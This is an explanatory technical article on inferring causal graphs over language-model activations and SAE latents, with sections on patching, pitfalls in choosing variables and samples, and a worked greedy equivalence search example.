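# Causal discovery on neural network activations and the testing of recovered edges against reference graphs

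## What a causal graph over activations is

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers causes and effects from data. Its algorithms take a table of measurements, with one row per case and one column per variable, and return a graph in which each variable is a point and arrows run from causes to effects. Researchers have applied them to medical, social-science and geophysical data, often where a controlled experiment would be impractical. More recently, some researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, have applied similar algorithms to quantities measured inside a network. Each row of their table is an input, such as a sentence, and each column is one of these quantities. They hope the resulting graph will show which quantities influence which others.

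### Activations, the residual stream and latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model's layers then transform these vectors one after another. An activation is the value of a unit inside the network for a given input. Activations change with the input, while the weights, the numbers the network learned in training, stay the same.

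Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. These components communicate through a running vector called the residual stream. An attention head, in the account of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), gathers information from the streams at the current and earlier tokens and writes the result to the current one. Writing here means adding. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the update for the stream z at token i as, in simplified notation,

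z_i′ = z_i + Σ_h H_h(z_1, …, z_i),

where the sum runs over the heads h of the layer; the MLP then adds its own output in the same way. Since nothing erases the stream between layers, *Tracr* (2023) likens it to a memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. A head in layer 1 can therefore affect a head in layer 9 directly, with no component in between taking part.

Single neurons make awkward variables for a causal graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe them as often polysemantic: one neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, probably because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual remedy. It is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few active features out of many. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature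 Circuits*, write the decomposition of an activation vector x as

x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x).

Each v_i is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and ε(x) is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The coefficient f_i(x) is the value of latent i on that input, and it is zero for most latents most of the time. Many papers use "feature" to mean a latent. For Pythia-70M, a small open model whose vectors have 512 entries, Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders 64 times as wide, so each autoencoder has 32,768 latents. Crowdworkers rated these latents significantly more interpretable than neurons.

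### Arrows and independence

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B, and every variable reachable from A by following arrows is a descendant of A. Data provide evidence about such a graph through conditional independence. A and C are independent given B if, once B is known, learning A adds no information about C.

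In an imaginary example, latent A responds to mentions of Paris, B to mentions of France, and C to mentions of the French language. Several causal graphs over these latents are plausible.

In a chain, A → B → C, "Paris" switches on "France", which switches on "French". A and C are correlated across the dataset, but because A influences C only through B, they are independent given B, meaning among inputs with the same value of B. In a fork, A ← B → C, "France" switches on both "Paris" and "French", so A and C are again correlated overall and independent given B. In a collider, A → B ← C, either "Paris" or "French" can switch on "France". If the dataset mentions Paris and the French language independently of each other, A and C are independent overall but become dependent given B, because when "France" is active and "Paris" is not, "French" is the likely reason.

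The arithmetic is short when the relations are linear and the noise Gaussian. The partial correlation of A and C given B is

ρ_AC·B = (ρ_AC − ρ_AB ρ_BC) / √((1 − ρ_AB²)(1 − ρ_BC²)),

and zero means conditional independence. With correlations of 0.8 between A and B and 0.5 between B and C, both the chain and the fork give A and C a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the numerator vanishes. In a collider with correlations of 0.6 on both arrows and none between A and C, the partial correlation is −0.36/0.64, or about −0.56. Conditioning on B has created a dependence out of nothing. It also follows that the collider leaves its own mark on the data, while no quantity of observations can tell the chain from the fork.

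For larger graphs the general rule is d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). A set of variables S blocks a path between two variables if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in S. S d-separates the two variables if it blocks every path between them.

The causal Markov condition links the graph to the data by assuming that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. Every d-separation in the graph then appears as an independence in the data. Faithfulness assumes, conversely, that the data contain only the independences the causal graph implies. Without it, an algorithm could not treat an independence as evidence about the graph's edges. Causal sufficiency means that every common cause of two measured variables is also measured. If the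 table for the fork above omits "France", an algorithm that assumes sufficiency will draw an edge between "Paris" and "French", although neither affects the other.

"Faithfulness" has another meaning in the interpretability literature. Marks and colleagues, among others, use it for the share of a model's performance that a circuit accounts for, which is unrelated to independences in data.

### Observing a feature and setting it

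Intervening on a variable distinguishes the chain from the fork. Statisticians write P(C | A = a) for the distribution of C among cases where A happens to equal a, and P(C | do(A = a)) for its distribution when an experimenter forces A to equal a. Forcing a variable removes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Forcing "Paris" on therefore raises "French" in the chain but has no effect on it in the fork, even though the two latents are equally correlated in both graphs.

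Experimenters can overwrite any activation in a neural network and let the computation continue, whereas they can seldom set variables at will in medicine or economics. The standard method is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures what changes. According to *PatchLens* (2026), this requires two prompts and three forward passes (runs of the model from input to output). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation, such as the output of a particular MLP, replaced by its saved value. If the model's scores for the next word move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The prompt that supplies the saved activations determines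 what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead locate activations that carry information about the language of the text.

Marks and colleagues express the result as an indirect effect,

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean),

where m is some measure of the output. For the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", m could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".

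Even a clean intervention can be misread. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a late component needs the right signal from both of two earlier ones, pasting one correct activation into a run on the wrong prompt restores nothing, because the other signal is still wrong, while pasting one wrong activation into a correct run breaks the behaviour. If either signal alone is enough, the correct activation restores the behaviour and the wrong one does not break it. An ordinary patch also spreads to everything downstream, so it cannot separate a direct effect of one component on another from an effect through a third. Separating them requires patching a single edge, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines as changing the activation only as an input to one chosen receiver.

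### The computational graph, the circuit and the inferred graph

At least three different objects go by the name of a graph of a network's internals, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The computational graph shows which components of a model feed into which others. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) defines an edge j → i as a connection from the output of component j to the input of component i. Anyone with the model's code can write this graph down, so nobody has to infer it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and one MLP, has 32,491 edges when the three inputs of each head (query, key and value) are counted separately: 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final output. The number grows quickly with larger models and finer nodes. When *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every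 token position its own copy of each component, GPT-2 small has about 590,000 edges on prompts from a common test task, and Meta's Llama-3-8B has over 25 million.

A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph that is said to carry out a task. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M picks the verb after a phrase like "The girls that the teacher sees". They found a circuit of 86 nodes in which some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others promote the matching verb form. They kept the circuit small enough to label by hand, and it accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance on the task. A circuit is specific to the task and prompts used to find it. It need not be the smallest subgraph that can do the task, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim that it is.

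A causal discovery algorithm produces the inferred graph. A researcher selects the features that serve as nodes, and the algorithm estimates the edges from recorded activations. For example, in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) recorded activations of GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets, kept the 64 most frequently active latents for each dataset, and fitted DAGs with between 226 and 260 edges.

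An arrow in an inferred graph need not match any edge in the computational graph. When the two latents are several layers apart, the arrow may represent many paths through unmeasured components. In the graphs of Meherab and colleagues, all 64 latents come from a single layer. The autoencoder computes them from the same vector, so none is an input to another, and the arrows can only summarise how the latents vary together.

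### Why infer a graph when the wiring is known

The computational graph is complete and correct, but it is little help in deciding which features matter. Because all components share the residual stream, each one has an edge to nearly every component that runs after it. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small are the same for every input and show little beyond the order of computation.

The graph stays dense when interpretable features replace the model's components. Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's MLPs with a relative of the sparse autoencoder and found that, on any one prompt, the result was "a very large fully connected neural network". Only about a hundred features are active at each token, but even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduced the behaviour explained by a fifth. The pruned graphs still often had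 tens of thousands of edges.

One could instead establish by experiment which edges matter, but exact experiments on latents take a lot of computation. Patching a latent once shows its total effect on everything later, so measuring total effects takes one run per latent and prompt. Measuring direct effects takes far more, because the experimenter has to isolate each pair of latents, and there are 32,768², or roughly a billion, pairs between two of the Pythia-70M autoencoders. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) give this amount of computation as their main reason for working from observation alone. They run the model once on each input, store the activations, and estimate the connections by regression.

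The argument from computing time is weaker than it first looks. Marks and colleagues avoid most of the individual experiments by approximating the indirect effect with a gradient, which scores every latent from two forward passes and one backward pass. The regression used by Yin and colleagues was about seven to eight times faster at picking out the latents relevant to a classification task, taking 36.5 seconds against 257.6 on Pythia-70M and 107.4 against 908.4 on Google's Gemma-2-9B. That saving is worth having, but the slower method still finished in about 15 minutes on the larger model.

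Perhaps a better reason to infer a graph from thousands of inputs is that it describes which activations tend to go together across all of them, whereas Ameisen and colleagues trace one prompt at a time. But the inferred graph depends on the assumptions above, and Yin and colleagues concede that causal sufficiency holds only approximately inside a transformer. They therefore present their regression as a map of the strongest dependencies rather than a set of exact causal effects.

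Causal discovery algorithms fall into two main families. Constraint-based algorithms, such as the PC algorithm of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, test pairs of variables for conditional independence, remove the edge between any pair they find independent, and orient as many of the remaining edges as they can. Score-based algorithms score each candidate graph on how well it fits the data, subtract a penalty for complexity, and search for the graph with the best score. For example, greedy equivalence search (GES) adds edges and then deletes them for as long as the score improves.

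## Choosing the variables and the samples

Both kinds of algorithm need a table of rows and columns, so a researcher must first arrange the activations into one. When GPT-2 small reads a 20-token prompt, its MLP neurons alone take 12 × 3,072 × 20 = 737,280 values, and each of its 144 attention heads also outputs a vector at every token. The researcher has to decide which of these numbers become columns, and whether a row stands for a token, a sentence, a prompt or a step of generation. These choices matter because, for some pairs of columns, an arrow in either direction would misrepresent the network.

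### What a column can measure

Neurons can be used as variables without any preparation, and the model computes with them directly. The MLP multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's output weights and adds the result to the residual stream. Their drawback is polysemanticity. If one neuron responds to both French towns and semicolons, its edges will mix the causes of the two responses. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims that circuits are sparse over neurons too, so neurons may be better variables than people usually assume.

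An attention head outputs a vector, but each cell of the table holds one number. Using the vector's length as that number loses the vector's content, since a head may write equally long vectors when it copies "Paris" and when it copies "Rome". Projecting the vector onto a direction keeps some of the content, but the researcher has to know which direction to use.

Linear probes supply directions for chosen concepts. The researcher fits a vector w so that its dot product with the activation vector x predicts a label, such as whether the text concerns France, and uses the score w·x as the variable. Two such scores have covariance w₁ᵀΣw₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so they can be correlated just because the two directions overlap. A probe can also detect information that is in the activations but that the model never uses.

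SAE latents provide thousands of readable variables without labels, but the variables depend on the autoencoder. Retraining with a different random seed may split one latent into several. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) allows for this when comparing two autoencoders trained on the same image model.

Researchers can also train latents to have specific meanings. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, added a classification loss to a sparse autoencoder so that each of twelve latents fires when a sentence expresses a particular symptom of depression or mania, such as guilt or risk-seeking. The resulting table has only twelve columns, all with known meanings, but anything they don't cover becomes an unmeasured variable.

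### What a row can stand for

Treating each token as a sample gives the most rows. Using sentences or prompts instead gives fewer rows and requires summarizing the activations of many tokens, usually by averaging them or taking the value at the last token.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that reading latents only at the last token can miss their effects. They selected latents by statistical association with a model's answers, then used a regression on each latent's last-token value to predict the effect of setting the latent to zero. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the regression predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected latents, even though the model's gradients indicated one. Nearly all of these latents never fire on the last token.

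Mixing prompts of different lengths is also a problem, because prompt length would then act as a common cause of many latents in the causal graph. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a token count. When they pooled the groups, differences between groups accounted for most of the typical regression slope. If all prompts follow one template, a researcher can avoid both problems by giving each latent a separate column at each position, but positions in free text seldom line up well enough for that.

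### Latents read from the same layer

Let x_t^(ℓ) be the residual stream at token t after layer ℓ. In one forward pass,

x_t^(ℓ) = F_ℓ(x_1^(ℓ−1), …, x_t^(ℓ−1)),

where F_ℓ stands for the whole of layer ℓ's update. No vector from layer ℓ appears on the right-hand side.

Suppose the model reads "In Paris people speak French", latent A fires on "Paris" in layer 6, and latent C fires on "French" in layer 6. An experimenter switches A off. The layer-6 vector at "French" comes from layer-5 vectors, which the experimenter has not touched, so C keeps its value exactly. The change can reach "French" in layer 7 at the earliest. The same goes for two latents at one token, where, as noted earlier, neither is an input to the other. In symbols, for any two latents i and j and any two tokens s and t, where i and s differ from j and t in at least one respect,

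f_j(x_t^(ℓ) | do(f_i(x_s^(ℓ)) = a)) = f_j(x_t^(ℓ)).

(This treats the intervention as setting the latent's recorded value. If someone adds the latent's direction to the vector and runs the encoder again, other latents at that token may change too, but only because their encoder directions overlap with it.)

The argument applies to any variables read at the same point in the computation, including heads that run in parallel. It doesn't apply to a head and the MLP of the same layer in GPT-2, because the MLP runs after the heads.

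| Position of the latents | Can A affect C? |
|---|---|
| Same layer, same token | No |
| Same layer, different tokens in one forward pass | No |
| A in an earlier layer, C at the same token or a later one | Yes |
| A in an earlier layer, C at an earlier token | No, because attention only looks back |
| C at a token the model processes after generating more text | Yes, through the generated text |

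An edge between same-layer latents must therefore come from shared causes or from selection. Shared causes are common because both latents depend on the same words and earlier activations. All the variation in the table comes from the choice of inputs. Yin and colleagues point out that activations are deterministic, so whatever their regression leaves unexplained is approximation error, not independent noise.

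Selecting which rows to keep can make independent variables correlated. Suppose two latents, A and C, are each active on half of all prompts, independently of each other, and a researcher discards the prompts on which neither is active. Three equally likely cases remain (A alone, C alone, both), and the correlation between A and C becomes −0.5. Keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly could have a similar effect.

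Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, fit exactly the kind of edge that the argument rules out. They model the latents z of a single layer as

z_t,i = Σ_τ Σ_j B_ijτ z_t−τ,j + Σ_j M_ij z_t,j + ε_t,i,

and call B the time-delayed and M the instantaneous causal relations. As claims about what one latent does to another in a forward pass, both are false. The coefficients may still describe the text, since a writer who opens a bracket usually closes it later. They may also stand in for an influence one layer down. The residual stream carries much of its content forward, so A in layer 6 may be nearly a copy of something in layer 5, which really can affect C in layer 6. Data from layer 6 alone cannot separate that possibility from a fork.

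When a model generates text, each word it writes becomes input for the next step and passes through every layer. A layer-6 latent at one step can therefore affect a layer-6 latent at the next step by changing the word the model picks. It can't have this effect when the text is fixed, as it usually is when researchers record activations, or when an intervention shifts the model's probabilities without changing the word it picks.

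Lee and colleagues take this approach. A model answers the same 30 questions at each of 50 steps. When it answers a question, it sees only the other 29 questions and their answers from the previous step. Any influence among answers therefore takes exactly one step, and the researchers look only for arrows from one step to the next. During the first 25 steps they also artificially increase one latent, which gives the arrows better support than observation alone would. Even so, an arrow from guilt to depressed mood could reflect other content in the same sentences, because each answer contains everything else the model wrote there.

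### Averages and zeros

Meherab and colleagues average the residual stream over each prompt and then encode the average, which can give a different result from encoding each token and averaging the latents. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, and a latent's encoder score is 10 on one token and −2 on the other 19, with negative scores clipped to zero. Encoding each token first gives an average of 10/20 = 0.5. Averaging the residual stream first gives a score of (10 − 38)/20 = −1.4, which is clipped to zero. Meherab and colleagues trained their autoencoder on averaged vectors, so its latents suit the data, but they describe whole prompts and may not correspond to anything at any single token.

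Averaging also removes word order. Attention can carry information from "Paris" to a later "French" but not back, and the average doesn't record which word came first. Causal discovery on the averages can therefore produce an arrow from a layer-3 latent to a layer-9 latent even if the layer-9 latent fired only on tokens before those where the layer-3 latent fired.

Most entries in a table of latents are zero. The autoencoder of Meherab and colleagues keeps 13 of 256 latents active on each prompt, and their graphs use 64 of the 256 as columns, so at least 51 of the 64 entries in every row are zero. When latents are rarely active, a single prompt can change their correlation a lot. If two latents each fire on 3 of 300 prompts and never together, their correlation is −0.01, but if they share one prompt, it rises to 0.33. Latents that never vary have no defined correlation, which produced some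 undefined values in the correlation analysis of Meherab and colleagues.

A zero also hides how far below the threshold the latent's encoder score was, and the model may respond to that difference because it works with the whole vector. If B lies between A and C in a chain, A and C can then stay dependent among the rows where B is zero, and an algorithm may add a false arrow from A to C.

### Competition for k places

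An autoencoder that keeps exactly k latents (a TopK autoencoder) forces them to compete. If one enters, another has to leave. Let s_i be 1 when latent i is active and 0 otherwise. The s_i always add up to k, which never varies, so

Σ_{j≠i} cov(s_i, s_j) = −var(s_i).

Every latent that is sometimes on and sometimes off must therefore have a negative covariance with at least one other. With 256 interchangeable latents, the average correlation is only −1/255, or about −0.004, which is too small to detect in 300 rows. But causal discovery conditions on other variables. Given the on-off states of the other 254 latents, the state of one of the remaining two determines the state of the other, so their partial correlation is −1. The language model does not cause this dependence, since it never runs the encoder.

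The effect is weaker in real tables because latents vary in strength as well as being on or off, and because dropping three quarters of the columns loosens the constraint. Choosing the 64 most frequently active latents tightens it again, since those latents fill most of the 13 places. Meherab and colleagues also penalise covariance between latents during training, which pushes the autoencoder to remove some of the dependence that the graph is meant to find.

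### Duplicate and opposite latents

A concept spread over several latents gives the table near-duplicate columns. Suppose A has a correlation of 0.5 with B, and B′ is a copy of B with a little added noise, so that B and B′ correlate at 0.99 and A and B′ at 0.495. The partial correlation of A and B given B′ is then about 0.08. With 300 rows, a test at the usual 5% level doesn't detect partial correlations below about 0.11, so it would remove the edge between A and B. It would also remove the edge between A and B′, because their partial correlation given B is exactly zero. A can therefore lose its edges to both columns even though it strongly affects the concept they represent.

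Duplicates can also make a variable appear to have an effect when it has none. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two coordinates always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, although changing that coordinate alone has no effect.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that latents active unusually often tend to have a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction, and that some of these frequent latents track a token's position in the text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains the pairing. Standard latents cannot be negative, so an autoencoder does best to represent a quantity that is active more than half the time with two latents, one for each sign. If that quantity is Gaussian with mean zero, the two latents have a correlation of −1/(π − 1),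 or about −0.47. An edge between them reflects the splitting of one variable, not the influence of one variable on another.

Selecting latents by how often they fire favours these pairs and leaves out rare latents, any of which might be a common cause of two that remain. Frequency is a convenient filter because it avoids columns that are nearly all zero, but it has no particular connection with causal importance.

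### Tokens from one prompt

With tokens as rows, 300 prompts of 100 tokens give 30,000 rows, but neighbouring rows resemble each other. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measure the resemblance with

c_ℓ(τ) = E[φ_{T−τ} · φ_T],

the average dot product of two layer-ℓ activation vectors τ tokens apart, after centring and scaling. In Gemma 2 9B the measure falls off more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Latents in deeper layers also stay active over longer stretches of text, and removing the persistent ones reduces the correlation. This makes sense if deep layers represent things like topic, which seldom change from one word to the next.

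If a latent stays on or off throughout each prompt, the 30,000 rows contain no more information about it than 300 would. A test that treats the rows as independent will accept correlations of about 0.011 as significant, when the correct threshold is nearer 0.11. For most latents, the effective number of samples is between 300 and 30,000.

The rows don't follow one common distribution either. *Priors in Time* (2025) finds that the correlation between activations changes along the sequence, and that representations hold more information at later positions. Mixing positions therefore makes position a common cause. Two latents that both become more active late in a text will be correlated even if nothing else connects them. Taking one token per prompt, at a fixed position, avoids both problems but discards most of the rows. Researchers who want to keep all the tokens can at least resample whole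 prompts when they estimate uncertainty.

### Whether latents affect the model at all

An arrow from a latent belongs in the graph only if the latent, or the direction it represents, affects the model. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that some may not, in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained two-block transformers on artificial languages and found latents that closely matched the grammar. In a language of arithmetic expressions, for example, one latent fired exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence. When they fixed this latent at its largest value, at zero and at the negative of its largest value, the model still produced the right number of expressions on sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more. Changing a latent for adjectives also had no visible effect on the sentences the model wrote.

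A null result of this sort is hard to interpret, because other latents may carry the same information and the model can recover it from other tokens. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives these as reasons not to rely on switching off single latents.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, reduced the ambiguity by using a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on it, matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction, and zeroed that latent on inputs containing only that feature. In a deliberately poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired on their feature, so zeroing them changed nothing, compared with 2 of 22 in a good autoencoder.

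The figure of 17, or 77%, may be misleading. Bal's abstract describes these features as having passed the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, but the body of the paper identifies only one that did, and the poor autoencoder's average recovery rate of 11% would put only two or three of the 22 above it. A second run gives fairer numbers because it counted only matches above the threshold. In that run, 3 of 18 features were inert in the poor autoencoder and 2 of 22 in the good one.

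In all five of those inert matches, one latent represents two features that point in opposite directions. Because the latent cannot go negative, it fires for one feature and stays silent for the other. When Bal forced it to a negative value, the silent feature responded 143 to 310 times as strongly as the other features did on average. The direction can therefore be used to intervene on the silent feature, but a column labelled with that feature would read zero whenever the feature was present. Bal also tested 83 concepts in GPT-2 small with a looser threshold of 0.5. Seven had a match, and one of those matches never fired, but seven matches are too few to estimate the rate of inert matches in real models.

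Larger tests on real models are more encouraging. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to one word and its variants. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, zeroing such a latent lowered the model's score for that word significantly more than zeroing a comparable latent did. But the effects were often small, and only 13% of latents for ordinary nouns moved the score by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of latents for numbers. The effects also varied with the type of autoencoder. After zeroing, the word's rank, read at the same layer, stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of LlamaScope latents, compared with 62–71% of GemmaScope latents on the Gemma 2 models. Single-word latents are also the easiest case, because people can agree on what they should do.

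Guo and colleagues tested latents for a wider range of tasks, including factual recall and arithmetic, in four models. When zeroing a latent had an effect, a gradient calculation predicted the direction of that effect 91–97% of the time. Predictions from a regression of the output on the latent were right only 17–35% of the time, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. In an example they picked afterwards, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent that their statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, but zeroing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

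## How greedy equivalence search builds a graph

Four variables can form 543 DAGs and ten can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, so scoring every DAG becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with no edges and changes one edge at a time, choosing the change that raises the score most. Christopher Meek proposed the algorithm in 1997. Its main guarantee depended on a conjecture of his, which *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search* (Chickering, 2002) proved.

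### The score

The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

S(G) = ln L(G) − (α/2) k ln n,

where L(G) is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting model with graph G, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of rows. The standard value of α is 1. Nazaret and Blei (2024), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, use 2 in most of their simulations, which doubles the penalty.

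In a linear Gaussian model, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus Gaussian noise. Apart from terms that are the same for every graph, its BIC is then a sum with one term per variable:

s(j, Pa_j) = −(n/2) ln σ_j² − (1/2) |Pa_j| ln n.

Here Pa_j is the set of parents of variable j, and σ_j² is the variance that remains after regressing j on them. A new parent multiplies this variance by 1 − r², where r is the partial correlation between the two variables given the parents that j already has. Adding the edge therefore changes the score by

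Δ = −(n/2) ln(1 − r²) − (1/2) ln n.

With 500 rows the penalty is 3.1, and an edge raises the score only if r is above about 0.11 in size.

GES relies on three properties of this score. The first is that it is decomposable, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve one variable and its parents. Adding an arrow into y therefore changes only y's term, so GES can evaluate the arrow with two regressions instead of refitting the whole graph.

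A score is score equivalent if it gives the same value to all DAGs in a Markov equivalence class. The formula for Δ illustrates this in the simplest case, since the correlation between A and B is the same in either order. BIC has this property, but some popular scores do not, such as K2, a Bayesian score for discrete data whose priors are not always consistent across graphs.

A score is locally consistent if, once the number of rows n is large enough, adding an arrow x → y to any DAG raises the score when x and y are dependent given y's existing parents and lowers it when they are independent. BIC is locally consistent for linear Gaussian models because its penalty for an extra edge grows with ln n. An edge that captures a real dependence improves the fit in proportion to n, which eventually exceeds the penalty. A useless edge improves the fit by only about 1/2 on average, regardless of n,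 so the penalty eventually outweighs it.

### Moving between equivalence classes

If a greedy search moved from one DAG to another, its result would depend on arbitrary choices. *Learning Equivalence Classes of Bayesian-Network Structures* (Chickering, 2002) gives a three-variable example. Suppose the first edge joins A and B. The graphs A → B and B → A have equal scores, so the search has to pick one at random. If it picks A → B, it can reach the collider A → B ← C by adding C → B, but no single addition or reversal produces that collider from B → A.

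GES avoids this by moving between equivalence classes. An insertion takes any DAG in the current class, adds an arrow, and moves to the class of the new DAG. A deletion works the same way but removes an arrow. GES stores only a CPDAG, which has an arrow where all members of the class agree on the direction and an undirected edge where they don't.

Chickering's operator Insert(x, y, T) adds x → y to the CPDAG and turns the undirected edge between y and each member of T into an arrow towards y. Let N be the set of variables that have an undirected edge to y and any kind of edge to x. The insertion is valid if

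- x and y have no edge between them;
- every member of T has an undirected edge to y and no edge to x;
- every two members of N ∪ T have an edge between them;
- every path from y to x that never runs against an arrow passes through N ∪ T.

These conditions ensure that some DAG in the class gives y exactly the parents N ∪ T ∪ Pa(y), and that the new arrow does not close a loop. The change in score is

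s(y, N ∪ T ∪ Pa(y) ∪ {x}) − s(y, N ∪ T ∪ Pa(y)).

GES lists all valid insertions, applies the one with the largest gain, and repeats until no insertion raises the score. It then does the same with deletions. Many implementations add a third phase that reverses arrows, which the theory doesn't require but which improves results on finite data. Choosing T takes the most computation. If y has ten eligible neighbours, there are up to 1,024 sets to try for one pair of variables.

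### A chain of three latents

Suppose a researcher records latents A, B and C on 500 prompts and finds correlations of 0.6 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.3 between A and C. A chain A → B → C would produce these correlations, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Adding an edge between A and B to the empty graph would raise the score by 108.5, compared with 68.8 for an edge between B and C and 20.5 for an edge between A and C. GES inserts the edge between A and B, without a direction yet.

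GES can now join B and C in two ways. The first makes B a collider, A → B ← C. In this case r is the partial correlation of B and C given A, which is 0.42, and the gain is 45.2. The second makes a chain or a fork with B in the middle and gains the full 68.8. The collider gains 23.6 less because it treats A and C as independent when they correlate at 0.3, which worsens the fit. GES chooses the second option because its gain is larger.

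The only edge left to consider is the one between A and C. Any arrow between them that doesn't create a cycle points to a variable that already has B as a parent. Given B, the partial correlation of A and C is zero, so adding the edge would now lower the score by 3.1, although it would have raised it by 20.5 at the start. The insertion phase therefore ends. Deleting either existing edge would lower the score by 68.8 or 108.5, so the deletion phase changes nothing, and GES returns A — B — C with both edges undirected.

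GES treats duplicate latents differently from the independence test described earlier, which removed A's edges to both B and its noisy copy B′. On the same 300 rows, GES first joins B to B′. It then joins A to B because this raises the score by 40.3, compared with 39.3 for joining A to B′. After that, joining A to B′ would not improve the score further. A therefore keeps one edge to the concept, but a small change in the sample could move that edge from B to B′.

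### A diamond, and why edges have to go

GES never had to correct itself on the chain. It does on a diamond, in which A → B, A → C, B → D and C → D, so that A affects D only through B and C. Let all four variables have variance 1, let A correlate at 0.8 with both B and C, and let

D = 0.525 B + 0.525 C + noise.

B and C then correlate at 0.64 with each other, and each correlates at 0.861 with D. A has no direct effect on D, but it correlates more strongly with D (0.84) than with B or C because D combines B and C, which averages out some of their separate noise.

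With 500 rows and sample correlations equal to these values, GES takes eight steps:

| Step | Change | Other parents in the comparison | Partial correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert B – D | none | 0.86 | 334.9 |
| 2 | Insert C – D | none | 0.86 | 334.9 |
| 3 | Insert A – D | none | 0.84 | 302.6 |
| 4 | Insert B – C | D | −0.39 | 38.5 |
| 5 | Insert A – B | C, D | 0.44 | 50.1 |
| 6 | Insert A – C | D | 0.28 | 17.0 |
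| 7 | Delete A – D | B, C | 0 | 3.1 |
| 8 | Delete B – C | A | 0 | 3.1 |

(Some steps are ties, such as the first two, but the order doesn't affect the result.)

The search makes its mistake at step 3, when it adds an edge between A and D. The two are independent given B and C together, but the class at that point is B — D — C, and none of its DAGs has both B and C as parents of D, so adding the edge raises the score. At step 4 the search adds an edge between B and C because they are dependent given D, as the causes of a collider usually are.

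After step 6 every pair of variables has an edge. Such a graph implies no independences, so stopping here would give no information about the structure. The deletion phase removes the two unneeded edges, leaving B → D ← C and undirected edges from A to B and from A to C, which is the correct equivalence class.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that the rows are independent draws from one distribution, and that some DAG over the measured variables satisfies the causal Markov condition and faithfulness for that distribution. It also assumes that the score is score equivalent and locally consistent. Under these assumptions, GES returns the Markov equivalence class of that DAG as the number of rows goes to infinity.

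Nazaret and Blei give the argument in three steps. When no insertion raises the score, every independence that the current graph implies also holds in the data, but the graph may still have too many edges, as the diamond did after step 6. After any deletion that raises the score, the independences that the graph implies still hold in the data. When no deletion raises the score either, the graph implies exactly the independences in the data, so its class is correct.

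The last step relies on Meek's conjecture, which Chickering proved. Suppose every independence that a graph H implies also holds in a graph G. Then G can be turned into H by adding edges one at a time and reversing covered edges, with this property preserved at every step. An edge x → y is covered if y's parents are exactly x and x's parents, and reversing it leaves the equivalence class unchanged. In reverse, these steps lead from a graph with too many edges to the true one through single deletions and covered-edge reversals, so the deletion phase cannot stop before it gets there.

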